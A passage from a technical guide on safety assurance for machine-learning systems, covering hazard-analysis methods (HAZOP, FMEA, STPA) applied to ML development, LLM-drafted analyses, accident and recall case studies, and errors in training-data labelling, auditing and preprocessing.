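For ordinary code, supporting Errors with only one claim is defensible in some cases. A reviewer can read a short program line by line, and a static analysis tool can sometimes prove that a certain kind of mistake is absent, so strong evidence about the artefact may make up for a poorly documented process. Relying on a good process to make up for weak evidence about the artefact is riskier, since the error in the Boeing 777's sensor unit survived a process that followed the aviation standard of its day.

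Some of the artefacts produced in developing a learned component are much easier to inspect than others. Converted code is perhaps the easiest, because engineers can run the same images through the trained model and the converted one and compare the outputs without understanding the weights. The argument about conversion can therefore rely mostly on the artefact claim, at least for the kinds of image they try.

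People can also inspect data, but there is usually too much to check it all. Suppose a training set has a million images, and in 200 of them annotators have left a kneeling person unmarked. An auditor who checks 5,000 images at random has a chance of about 0.9998⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, of seeing none of the 200. Someone who reads the labelling rule and thinks about posture could find the mistake in minutes. For errors that affect rare cases, evidence about the process may therefore be stronger than an audit and take less work to gather. An audit is still needed to find mistakes that annotators make despite a good rule.

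The trained model is especially hard to review because a reviewer cannot read its weights like code. The process claim is not enough on its own, because training involves chance. Two runs of the same approved process produce different models, and one may meet its safety requirement while the other fails. The process evidence is the same for both, so it cannot show which model meets the requirement.

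The artefact claim cannot stand alone either, because its evidence comes almost entirely from the model's behaviour. Mathematical proof helps only a little. Paterson and colleagues report that proofs of robustness do not yet scale to the large networks used in many industrial applications. The 2021 guidance adds that a guarantee for tiny changes to the pixels of one image reveals little about how the model will behave in rain. The remaining evidence has to come from testing, and test results are meaningful only if the developers did not train on the test images or tune the model to them. If verification images leaked into the training set, the model could score well because it had learned those images. Only records of how people handled the data, which are process evidence, could reveal the leak.

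For the trained model, "at least 1 of 2" should therefore become "both". This rule is hard to meet for a team that starts from somebody else's pretrained model, because the team may have no records of how the supplier collected the data or ran the training. The team can still test the model thoroughly, but it should record the missing process evidence as an assurance deficit and explain why the remaining evidence is strong enough for the intended use.

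## How to find the development errors that could cause harm

The claims in the safety argument require a list of potentially hazardous errors for each stage of development. Engineers can search for these errors in two directions. In a forward search, they consider how each development step could go wrong and what would follow. In a backward search, they start from a harm and look for mistakes that could have led to it.

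Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, describes how a problem in development can lead to a safety-related failure. The problem, such as a shortage of night images, leaves the trained model with a weakness, which Burton calls an insufficiency. The weakness causes a wrong output only when an input exposes it, and the wrong output becomes a safety-related failure if later processing does not compensate for it. In the imaginary pedestrian detector, a comparison with radar might still make the car brake for a person the model missed.

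Burton sets aside faults in the hardware and ordinary software that run the model, because existing functional safety standards cover them. But a search of the whole development process has to include these faults, since a conversion fault and a data fault can look the same from the outside. Burton also asks analysts to consider anything that could weaken a safety measure. For example, a team may plan to correct a bias by adding a certain kind of data and then find that no such data exist.

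### Guidewords for every development step

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) is a forward search that chemical engineers developed in the 1970s. A team divides a plant into parts, called nodes, and combines guidewords such as "no", "more" or "late" with attributes of each node, such as flow. Each combination describes a possible deviation from what the designers intended. The team asks what could cause each deviation and what it would lead to.

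Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) adapted this method to machine learning in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* and called the result HILLS. Their example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a learned object detector to help it find a dock.

1. The team splits the subject into three levels. The system level holds the user, the hardware and the flow of data between components. The machine-learning lifecycle level holds development steps such as data collection, labelling, preprocessing, the choice of training settings and deployment. The third level is the inside of the model, where each node is a layer or a block of layers.
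2. At each node, the team combines guidewords with attributes. Some of the old words get new meanings. "Less" refers to an amount of data instead of an amount of water, and "part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. Qi and colleagues add "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (an attacker has altered the data) and "incapable" (nobody can label some of the data).
3. For each deviation, the team records the consequence, the causes and possible mitigations. At the system level the consequence is a hazard, such as an erratic path through the water. At the two lower levels it is a latent hazard, which cannot lead directly to an accident because no hardware is involved. A wrong label has to pass through training, the model and the vehicle's controls before anything hits the dock.
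4. The team links the latent hazards to the system hazards.

The team works from the top level down. It can stop before reaching the model's layers if it has already found and mitigated all the hazards at the higher levels. This saves work, but it relies on the team being able to tell when it has found them all.

The published entries for labelling are too general for a safety case. The entry for the deviation "wrong label" gives "low prediction accuracy" as the latent hazard and human mistakes as the cause. The suggested mitigations are a sanity check on the labels and a classifier whose reliability on critical objects stays above a threshold X, which Qi and colleagues do not specify. "Low prediction accuracy" does not identify which objects the vehicle will miss, and a team that blames human mistakes may retrain its annotators when the labelling rule is at fault. The guidewords are more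 useful than these entries suggest if the team follows each one to a specific failure.

### Three guidewords applied to the labelling of head scans

In this example, software examines CT scans of the head and moves those with suspected bleeding to the front of a radiologist's queue. To train it, annotators mark the bleeds on several thousand old scans, and this labelling step is the node. The percentages in the table are placeholders, and a real team would derive its own from the hazard.

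| Guideword | Development error | Failure of the software | Effect on the patient | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of | The labelling rule covers only bright areas of fresh blood, so annotators leave older bleeds unmarked | It does not flag an older bleed that has become as grey as the brain around it | The patient waits in the ordinary queue while the blood presses on the brain | It flags at least 95 per cent of older bleeds, judged against follow-up scans or surgery |
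| Wrong | Annotators copy labels from emergency reports, which overlooked some thin bleeds | It does not flag thin bleeds next to the skull | The patient gets worse before anyone reads the scan closely | It flags at least 95 per cent of bleeds under 5 mm thick, judged by two specialists who have not seen the first report |
| Incapable | Annotators cannot judge blurred scans, so the team discards them | It gives a confident "no bleed" on a scan blurred by movement | A confused patient who could not lie still loses priority | It sends every scan that fails an image-quality check straight to a person |

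All three errors would appear as "low prediction accuracy" in an entry written in the published style, but they need different remedies. More careful annotators would not help with the first error, and better labels would not help with the third because the affected scans never reach the annotators.

How much each error matters depends on the hospital. The system hazard is that a patient with a bleed waits while nobody knows the scan is urgent. If radiologists clear the queue within 20 minutes, a missing flag causes little delay. With an overnight backlog of six hours, the same labelling rule could lead to a patient's death. The software may even lengthen the wait for unflagged scans, because flagged ones move ahead of them. The people who write the labelling rule probably do not know any of this, so the analysis needs someone who knows how the hospital will use the software.

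### Linking a latent hazard to a system hazard

Qi and colleagues propose two ways to connect the levels. One is to match guidewords. If the team has recorded "no action" at the system level and "no localisation" at the lifecycle level, it notices the shared word "no" and asks whether one causes the other. They acknowledge that experts choose guidewords subjectively and that matching works only when the experts happen to choose the same ones. Matching fails in the head-scan example because the error is a "part of" deviation in the labelling rule and the hazard is a "late" deviation in the reading of the scan, even though the error plainly causes the hazard.

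Their other proposal is a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes to effects and gives each link a probability. The probabilities in their example are illustrative, and they call using such networks in practice an open challenge. It is hard to see how a team could credibly estimate the probability that a given labelling rule omits something.

Burton's chain is more practical. The team writes down the development error, the weakness it would leave in the model, the inputs that would expose the weakness, the wrong output, and the reason nothing downstream would catch it. Somebody can then check each link separately. For instance, to check the link from rule to weakness, a specialist can relabel 200 scans with older bleeds and run the model on them.

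Guideword analysis had known limits before it was applied to machine learning. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that the number of combinations grows rapidly when analysts consider too many deviations or go into too much detail, and that success depends heavily on the analyst and on how the team works together. Even five development steps with four attributes each give 200 combinations when each attribute is paired with ten guidewords. The evidence for HILLS comes from one underwater vehicle and does not include a count of what HILLS found that an ordinary HAZOP would have missed.

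### Failure modes compared with control actions

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is another common method in safety engineering. Analysts go through a process step by step and list the ways each step can fail, with the causes, effects and existing controls. They then score each failure for severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) gives frequencies for two of these scales. Occurrence ranges from under 0.01 per cent to over 5 per cent, and the chance that a failure goes unnoticed ranges from under 1 in 10,000 to over 1 in 5.

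System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom, and what feedback comes back. For each instruction, they ask whether it would be hazardous if it were missing, wrong, too early, too late, stopped too soon or continued too long. The hazardous cases are called unsafe control actions. Finally, the analysts look for reasons each might occur.

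Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both methods to one development step, filtering the training data for a text-to-image model. The FMEA identified 22 failure modes. In 18, a filter caught too little, caught too much or did not work at all, and the other four involved unintended behaviour. In one, a filter meant to remove non-English text also removed new English words and words particular to certain social groups.

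The STPA identified 22 unsafe control actions and found the problem with new words too. It also found coordination failures between people. For example, the team responsible for data guidelines might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late for anyone to build the filters. The FMEA missed this because its list of steps contained only the filters.

The equal totals do not show that the methods are equally powerful, since the analysts examined only four of the six control actions in their diagram. One person led all the analyses, which took 10 to 12 hours each, so ideas could easily have carried over from one method to the other. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and Rismani and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. The image generator was a tool for artists, so the analyses dealt with losses of things like creativity and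 reputation rather than injury. Still, the difference between the two sets of findings makes sense, because each method can find only what its starting diagram includes.

In the head-scan project, a team using FMEA on labelling would ask how an annotator might mark a scan wrongly. A team using STPA would include the clinical lead who writes the labelling rule in its diagram, and ask what happens if a corrected rule arrives after the annotators have finished half the scans. The dataset would then contain labels based on two definitions of a bleed. A team using HAZOP could find this error too, but only if it had made the issuing of rules a node and considered the guide word "late".

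The risk priority number, which multiplies the scores for severity, occurrence and detection, can rank a nuisance above a severe fault. A fault scored 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection gets 40, while a nuisance scored 3, 5 and 5 gets 75. A team should therefore rank faults by severity before it considers the risk priority number. The occurrence score is also harder to interpret for systematic errors. A faulty labelling rule affects every scan of the relevant kind, so the useful frequency is how often the software will receive such scans in the hospital.

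### Extending the analysis into development

Most safety analysts who apply STPA to learned systems have analysed only the finished product. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers, and its summary lists only two that modelled the development process as well as operation. The paper also introduces DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, and extends the analysis to the layers of the model.

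DeepSTPA was tried on an emergency braking system that learned by trial and error in simulation, using a reward that developers define for good behaviour. Plain STPA could show that the braking component might fail to give the right signal. DeepSTPA traced this failure back to an "incomplete reward function", for instance because a developer had left out a secondary goal. This is useful because a bad reward function has to be fixed by the developers rather than in the car.

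The comparison between the two methods is weak. Qi and colleagues rated DeepSTPA as comprehensive and high-cost, and an earlier STPA of emergency braking as partial and low-cost. They reported no totals for either method and did not check whether the additional hazards were real. They acknowledge that a diagram with more control actions will yield more unsafe ones. Some of the resulting requirements, such as applying data augmentation during training, are general good practice that a reviewer could not test against a hazard.

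The car industry now expects some analysis of this kind. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, includes a safety analysis of the dataset in its data lifecycle. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists FMEA, STPA, HAZOP and fault trees among the recommended methods for AI models. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, find that researchers have seldom turned the desired properties of a dataset into measurable limits and verifiable evidence.

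When time is limited, a guideword analysis or an FMEA by the people who do the work seems the best first pass over a training pipeline. STPA is worth adding where several teams or suppliers pass data and requirements to one another. If a team has time for only one method, its list of steps should at least include the people who write the rules.

### What language models add

These analyses take many hours, but language models can draft them in minutes. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to apply a modified STPA to an app that recommends hiking trails. The model helped them list 145 losses for 20 groups of people and then 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50 under human supervision. Analysing all the losses cost less than two dollars.

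The model made it easy to list hazards, and the hard part was deciding which to pursue. The 50 hazards included recommending trails during dangerous conditions, which could kill a hiker. The three that Hong and colleagues chose to develop further concerned poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard and users' inability to withdraw consent. That choice was reasonable for a demonstration, but a safety team would need to begin with the dangerous trail recommendations.

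*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects results from several earlier trials. In one, 64 per cent of the responses contained useful information. In a trial of four models on HAZOP, between 19 and 37 per cent of the scenarios were semantically valid. In another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 generated. Newer models may well do better, but these figures are a good reason not to put raw output into a safety case.

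Siddique is more concerned about how a model's list affects the engineer. Someone who starts from the list tends to check its items instead of looking for what it lacks, and may doubt a hazard that is not on it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also cut the time for the whole analysis. By his own estimate, engineers in this position spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort on checking. His predictions about performance come from a mathematical model, not from an experiment with safety engineers. The concern is still plausible, because research on automation in other professions has found similar habits.

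The precaution he derives takes little effort. Engineers can do their own analysis first and then use the model to look for gaps, or a lead analyst can merge separate analyses from the engineers and the model. In the head-scan project, a model might well suggest motion blur, but it is less likely to point out that this hospital's annotators copied their labels from emergency reports.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) treats the analysis tool as another possible source of error. Such tools can cite safety standards that do not exist, write constraints too vague to test, and leave no record of which prompt produced which result. The paper's tool creates an empty entry for every combination of controller, action and type of error. To prevent accidental omissions, the language model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. The tool also blocks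 export of any report that fails its automatic checks, unless an engineer records a reason for overriding them.

With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. These totals do not show how many of the entries were correct or what was missing. A language model draws the diagram in this tool, and filling in every entry guarantees completeness only for what that diagram includes. If the diagram leaves out the person who writes the labelling rule, none of the entries will concern that rule.

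### Working backwards from accidents and recalls

A team can't calculate what share of all hazardous errors its analysis has found, because the total is unknown before the system enters service. It can partly check the analysis by tracing the failure behind a real accident back through Burton's chain and asking whether its own list of errors would have included the cause.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it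 stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. When it finally detected the danger, it suppressed braking for another second, a delay Uber had built in because of false alarms.

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. It also found that the design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. This is a specification error, because any competent analysis of city streets would include them. Discarding the pedestrian's earlier movements and delaying the brakes were design decisions of the kind found in ordinary software.

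The NTSB's findings do not show what caused the unstable classification. It could have been too few images of people pushing bicycles, labels with no category for them, or a problem in training. A team that looked only for data errors would have missed most of what the investigators could establish.

Recall reports are shorter, and the manufacturer writes them. In December 2023, two driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle. Waymo recalled the software in 444 vehicles in February 2024. It said the cars had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because of a persistent mismatch in orientation between the pickup and the tow truck. The second collision is a very clear sign of a systematic error. But readers can't tell from Waymo's explanation whether the training data lacked badly towed vehicles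 or a programmer had written a rule assuming that vehicles move in the direction they face.

In May 2024, another empty Waymo car hit a telephone pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley, and Waymo recalled 672 vehicles in June. This time the company identified two conditions that had to coincide. The software had given the pole a low damage score, so it treated a collision with it as minor, and the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface. The missing edge is a data error that somebody could have looked for. It is unclear whether a learned model or a hand-set value produced the low score. Because Waymo corrected both the software and the map, outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

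Totals from larger collections of reports also give a developer no way to work out which step of development to improve. For example, Hawkins and colleagues cite 87 recalls of infusion pumps in the United States between 2005 and 2009, and more than 56,000 problem reports to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which traced some of the problems to software defects. About 1 per cent of the reports concerned deaths and 34 per cent serious injuries.

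A backward search from public records can test whether a list covers the right kinds of failure, but it seldom reveals the original mistake. The developers are better placed to find it because they have the labelling rules, the data and the training logs. To tell the possible causes apart, they can retrain with corrected labels or run the original and converted models on the same input. This works only if they kept the exact versions in use when the failure happened.

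### Which errors to pursue

Any of these searches will produce more errors than a team can investigate. Hawkins and colleagues allow the team to set aside errors that could not become hazardous, which works as long as someone can tell which errors those are. In the head-scan project, the team can set aside a misspelt hospital name in a field that the model never receives, but it must investigate the rule about bright areas.

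Usually nobody can tell whether a single wrong label could cause harm. To measure the effect of one wrong label among a million, a team would have to retrain the model with that label corrected, and chance differences between training runs would probably hide the effect. It is therefore more practical to assess classes of errors with a common cause, such as all the older bleeds that the labelling rule excluded. The team can set a class aside if it can identify the step at which the errors would stop leading to a hazard. If it can neither trace the class to a hazard nor identify such a step, the class should stay on the list, because a failure to trace the harm is weak evidence that there is none.

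For errors that nobody can trace, York's fallback is best practice backed by experience of incidents. This is harder to apply to learned software than to the software York had in mind. The Tempe and Waymo records describe what the vehicles did wrong but mostly don't establish whether data, training or code was responsible, so they provide little of the experience needed. Until investigators and manufacturers publish more about where errors originate, developers will have to rely largely on their own test failures and near misses, and they should acknowledge in the safety case that this evidence is limited.

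## Errors in data, and how to prevent and detect them

Consistent mistakes in training data do more harm than isolated ones. If one annotator overlooks one pedestrian, a million other images outweigh the mistake. But if every annotator leaves out people half hidden behind parked cars, training pushes the model to treat them as background, and the car will fail to react to them. A team can introduce consistent mistakes while collecting, labeling, preprocessing, augmenting or splitting its data, and a check that catches one may miss another.

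### The four data properties

Under AMLAS, the team writes requirements for four properties of its data and then checks the data against them. The examples in the third column come from the 2021 guidance by Hawkins and colleagues. The last column adds an error that the check could miss.

| Property | What the requirement covers | Example | An error that could get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How closely the data match the place and equipment of use | X-ray images come from the types of machine in use in UK hospitals | The machines are right, but staff at the collection site position patients differently |
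| Completeness | Whether the data include every condition the system must handle | Images show sunlight, cloud, rural roads with headlights and urban street lighting | Nobody listed low sun on a wet road |
| Accuracy | How far samples and labels may differ from the truth | Annotators record a pedestrian's position as the point of the body closest to the roadway | The labelling rule leaves out kneeling people |
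| Balance | How the samples divide between classes or groups | The data on kidney patients include enough women as well as men | The numbers are equal, but one group's labels are worse |

A team can check whether its data are complete by counting the examples of each combination of relevant conditions. In one of the guidance's examples, a system sorts road signs into 43 classes. The team distinguishes seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, from a clear view to a sign that is 70 per cent covered, which gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Counting the images in each might show that the data contain no half-covered 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems cannot fill every combination, and they ask the team to explain why the remaining gaps do not matter.

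The total depends on which dimensions the team chose. Adding four levels of dirt on the lens as a dimension would raise it to 67,424. A dataset could also fill all 16,856 combinations and contain no signs with graffiti, because graffiti is not one of the dimensions. Errors found by a guideword analysis are a good source of dimensions.

The 2021 guidance applies balance to groups such as men and women as well as to classes of object. Paterson and colleagues apply it mainly to classes and treat coverage of other features as completeness. Either heading will do, provided that somebody writes the requirement. Paterson and colleagues also say that verification data need not be balanced or complete, because these data should contain a disproportionate number of difficult cases. The overall score on verification data therefore does not estimate how often the model will fail in service, and the team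 needs a separate score for each condition.

### Collecting from the wrong people or the wrong sensor

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a model to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in hospital patients. According to *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*, a 2026 review, the data came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, 93.6 per cent of them male. The model predicted 55.8 per cent of the episodes up to 48 hours before doctors recognised them. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 92.1 per cent, which is the chance that it ranks a random patient who develops the condition above a random patient who does not. Guessing gives 50 per cent.

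Researchers led from the University of Michigan later reproduced key aspects of the model. Among patients with stage 3 injury, the most severe, the AUC was about 84 per cent for men and 71 per cent for women, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women*. An overall score would barely show this gap. AUCs do not average exactly, but a shortfall of 13 points in 6.4 per cent of patients lowers a weighted average by only about 0.8 points. Testing on patients held back from the same dataset would not reveal the gap either, unless the team scored men and women separately.

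Hawkins and colleagues argue that the developers should have set an explicit requirement for gender balance. Such a requirement would have exposed the shortage of women, but it might not have corrected the model. Although only 6.4 per cent of the dataset was female, it included about 45,000 women, so a lack of examples may not be the whole explanation. Fierce Biotech also reported that the problem may have no quick fix.

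Newer work suggests that the gap is not inherent to the task. *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* tested two types of model on intensive-care patients, including by training models on one sex and using them on the other. After the researchers corrected for how common the injury was in each group, both types transferred well. The 2026 intensive-care warning system in *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* had an AUC of about 0.82 to 0.84 for both women and men. These studies used different patients and methods from the Michigan study, so they do not refute its result, but they suggest that the poor performance in women may have a correctable cause.

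A model can also fail when it is used at a new hospital. In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested a kidney-injury model across six US health systems and concluded that performance is likely to deteriorate at a new site because risk factors differ between populations. Only data from the new site can reveal the deterioration, so a hospital that buys such a model needs to test it locally before relying on its predictions.

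Sensors cause similar errors. Dust or a flaw on a camera's lens puts the same mark on every photograph it takes. If one eye clinic has a dusty camera and unusually sick patients, a model could learn to treat the dust as a sign of disease. Randomly selected test images would include photographs with the same dust, and the model would score well on them. To expose the mistake, the team can hold back all the images from one clinic for testing or compare results camera by camera.

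### Labelling rules and labelling slips

If an annotator overlooks a bleed that the labelling rule covers, a second annotator will often catch the slip. One measure in the AMLAS guidance, for a system that detects bush fires from satellite images, is to have at least three people agree on each label. This helps to catch slips, but it doesn't reveal a wrong rule, because all three people would follow it.

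Diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes, shows how much the method of settling labels matters. Doctors grade it on a five-point scale from none to proliferative, partly by looking for microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retinal specialists grade 1,958 photographs independently. The specialists then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus, a process called adjudication.

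Each specialist working alone caught between 74.4 and 82.1 per cent of the cases that the consensus graded as moderate or worse disease, and a majority vote of the three caught 88.1 per cent. The vote therefore missed about one in eight of the cases that the same three people recognised after discussion. A majority vote corrects a mistake made by one grader, but if two of the three overlook a faint bulge, their mistake becomes the label.

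The discussions also revealed that the specialists were applying different rules, which agreement rates alone would not have shown. For a related condition, swelling at the centre of the retina, some specialists had been referring patients with fatty deposits up to two disc diameters from the centre (the disc is the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye), whereas the protocol set the limit at one. The boundaries between grades were also vague, so the specialists had to agree on more precise definitions.

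Hawkins and colleagues cite this study as showing that the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors when adjudicated labels replaced majority-vote ones. Better training labels are an unlikely explanation, because Krause's team trained the model on more than 1.6 million images without adjudicated labels. The team used adjudicated labels only for the 3,737 images used to tune the model's settings and the 1,958 used to test it. Much of any such reduction probably came from measuring the model more fairly. Fairer measurement is still valuable, and this suggests that a team with a limited budget should have its experts adjudicate the tuning and test labels first.

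Adjudication cannot correct errors caused by information missing from the image. Diagnosing the swelling properly usually takes a stereoscopic photograph or a depth scan. The specialists had neither, so they used the fatty deposits as a stand-in, which can miss some patients even when three experts agree. Comparing a sample of the labels with depth scans would show how many patients were missed.

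Krause's team also had two labelling rules in one dataset. Some images came from clinics that gave each eye a single grade from three photographs, so a photograph could be graded as diseased even though the damage was visible only in another one. The team trained the model to predict the clinic's grade and the ophthalmologists' grade as separate outputs. This is a sensible precaution whenever a rule changes partway through labelling, as in the earlier example of the head scans with two definitions of a bleed.

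### People missing from both training and test labels

Suppose the test images for the imaginary pedestrian detector contain 10,000 pedestrians. Annotators left 300 of them unlabelled because they were partly hidden, and the training images have the same omission. The detector finds 9,603 of the 9,700 labelled pedestrians and none of the 300 unlabelled ones.

- Reported detection rate: 9,603 / 9,700 = 99.0 per cent.
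- True detection rate: 9,603 / 10,000 = 96.0 per cent.

The true miss rate is about four times the reported one, and the car misses every partly hidden person it meets.

The omission disappears from the results only when the training and test labels share it. If only the training labels had it, the test would count the 300 people as misses and somebody would investigate. If only the test labels had it, the detector would find many of these people and the test would record false alarms, which an engineer might look at. When both sets have it, the test also penalises a better model. A detector that found 200 of the 300 would get 200 extra false alarms, and a team choosing a model on test results might reject it.

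Researchers have measured errors of this kind in public driving data. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four widely used image collections. Annotators drew a box around every object they could see, and at least 11 people then judged what each object was. Missing labels were the main type of error in all four. In KITTI, a set of street scenes, relabelling raised the number of labelled objects from 39,597 to 63,348.

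The researchers then scored detectors on the old and new labels using average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects, placing boxes well and avoiding false alarms. RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3. That put it below Grounding DINO, a general detector that finds objects from text descriptions, which rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Grounding DINO's score probably rose because some of its supposed false alarms were real objects that nobody had labelled.

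KITTI is an extreme case. Its original annotators deliberately marked some regions as "don't care" and left the objects there unlabelled. The new labels include those objects, so much of the fall reflects a change of rule rather than carelessness. RT-DETR-L lost only about five points on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and gained about four on the street scenes of Cityscapes. Penquitt and colleagues found that the ranking of models stayed largely stable. Still, a developer who trains and tests on KITTI's original labels would learn nothing about the objects in the "don't care" regions.

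How many of the missing labels matter depends on the size of the objects and how certain the annotators are. In an earlier study of pedestrians alone, *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) rechecked 1,497 KITTI images with 896 pedestrian labels. They found 228 missing pedestrians and 156 badly placed boxes when they counted only people at least 25 pixels high and outside the "don't care" regions. Under their strictest criteria, which required a height of at least 40 pixels and strong agreement among annotators, 42 pedestrians were missing. With no size limit and the "don't care" regions included, 683 pedestrians were missing.

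A safety team needs to know how far ahead the car must detect people to choose among these figures. With a camera whose focal length is 720 pixels, for example, a person 1.7 metres tall appears 40 pixels high at 1.7 × 720 / 40 ≈ 31 metres. A car at 50 km/h that takes one second to react and brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road needs about 38 metres to stop, and at that distance the person is only 32 pixels high. A label check that ignores everything under 40 pixels would leave out people the car should already be responding to.

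### What a label audit can establish

In a label audit, people recheck a random sample of the labels. Suppose they check *n* labels, drawn independently, and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
- For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

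An audit that finds no errors in 5,000 images gives an upper bound of 0.06 per cent on the error rate, or 600 faulty images in a million. The earlier example of 200 images with an unmarked kneeling person is well below this bound. To lower the bound to 200 in a million, the auditors would have to check 15,000 images without finding an error. If they find one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of images checked.

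The formula assumes that auditors notice every error they meet. If they notice only a fraction *s* of the errors, the chance of finding none is (1 − *sp*)ⁿ and the bound becomes 3/(*sn*). With *s* = 0.8, the bound for the 5,000 images is 0.075 per cent. An auditor who follows the same wrong rule as the annotators notices none of the errors that the rule causes. For those errors *s* is zero, and the formula gives no bound however many labels the auditor checks.

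The recheck of KITTI's pedestrians came close to this situation. Annotators judged whether each box showed a real human and what the person was doing. Only people who were standing, walking or running counted as pedestrians, in keeping with KITTI's separate class for people who are sitting. That made sense for a comparison with the original labels, but the kneeling man from the earlier example would score low as a pedestrian in the corrected labels too. To catch an error in the rule, a team can give some images to people who have read the safety requirement but not the labelling instructions, and ask them to mark everyone the car must not hit. Where their marks differ from the labels, somebody should examine the rule.

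Auditors should sample images rather than existing labels, because every existing label can be correct while hundreds of people are unlabeled. The street-scene studies suggest that missing labels are the more common mistake. The samples also have to be independent. If 5,000 images come from 50 drives, and each drive had one annotator, the audit may support a bound closer to 3/50 than to 3/5,000 for mistakes specific to one annotator.

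Hiding the existing label from the auditor also helps. Penquitt and colleagues compared annotators who saw a proposed class with annotators who did not. For kitchen objects in COCO, the proposal raised the average probability of that class by 16.8 percentage points. For KITTI it had no such effect, presumably because people seldom confuse a car with a pedestrian.

Automatic tools can direct auditors to suspicious images, but they do not replace a random sample. In the 2026 tests, the best method was to list the objects that a detector reported but the labels lacked, sorted by the detector's confidence. At its best setting, it found between 44 and 62 per cent of the real label errors, depending on the collection. More elaborate methods did worse, although earlier studies had reported good results for them on deliberately planted errors. In the 2025 recheck, the tools missed up to 66 per cent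 of the errors, mainly because the detectors never reported the people missing from the labels, and a detector trained on labels without hidden people is poor at finding such people.

Correcting data can introduce new errors. The cheapest method Penquitt and colleagues tried, which asked annotators only whether a box contained a pedestrian, introduced several hundred. Splitting the question in two and collecting more answers for doubtful cases introduced far fewer. The full procedure took about two minutes of human work per box.

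By the same bound, to support a claim that the model misreads at most 5 per cent of signs in one combination of conditions, a team needs about 3 / 0.05 = 60 images of that combination, and the model must read them all correctly. For all 16,856 combinations in the road-sign grid, that comes to just over a million images. One image of each combination would satisfy a simple completeness check but reveal almost nothing about error rates.

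### Preprocessing that removes the evidence

Preprocessing turns raw data into a form that the model can use, often by shrinking images. The model that Krause's team improved on received photographs of 299 × 299 pixels, in which a microaneurysm may occupy one pixel or less. A microaneurysm that filled one pixel at that size would cover about 6.8 pixels at 779 × 779. The graders had worked from full-resolution photographs, so a correct label could depend on a detail that was missing from the model's input. An audit of the labels would not find this problem, so somebody has to check whether a specialist could still grade the shrunken images.

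Poor test labels can hide such a mistake. When Krause and colleagues scored their models against majority-vote labels, higher resolution only slightly improved detection of mild or worse disease. Against the adjudicated labels, higher resolution raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984, though going above about 450 × 450 pixels added little. A team with only the majority-vote labels could reasonably have decided that low-resolution images were good enough.

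Filling in missing values is also risky. Hawkins and colleagues report that between 30 and 80 per cent of values can be missing from clinical data. In their example, a team estimates missing blood pressures from patients' ages, because the two are correlated. A 35-year-old with dangerously high pressure that nobody measured then gets a typical value for that age, and so does every similar patient.

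The team can test the method by hiding some known values and comparing the estimates with them. This reveals a bad formula, but not whether unmeasured patients differ from measured ones, for instance because nurses skip the measurement when someone looks well. To find that out, the hospital has to measure a sample of the patients it would normally have skipped.

### Augmentation and simulation

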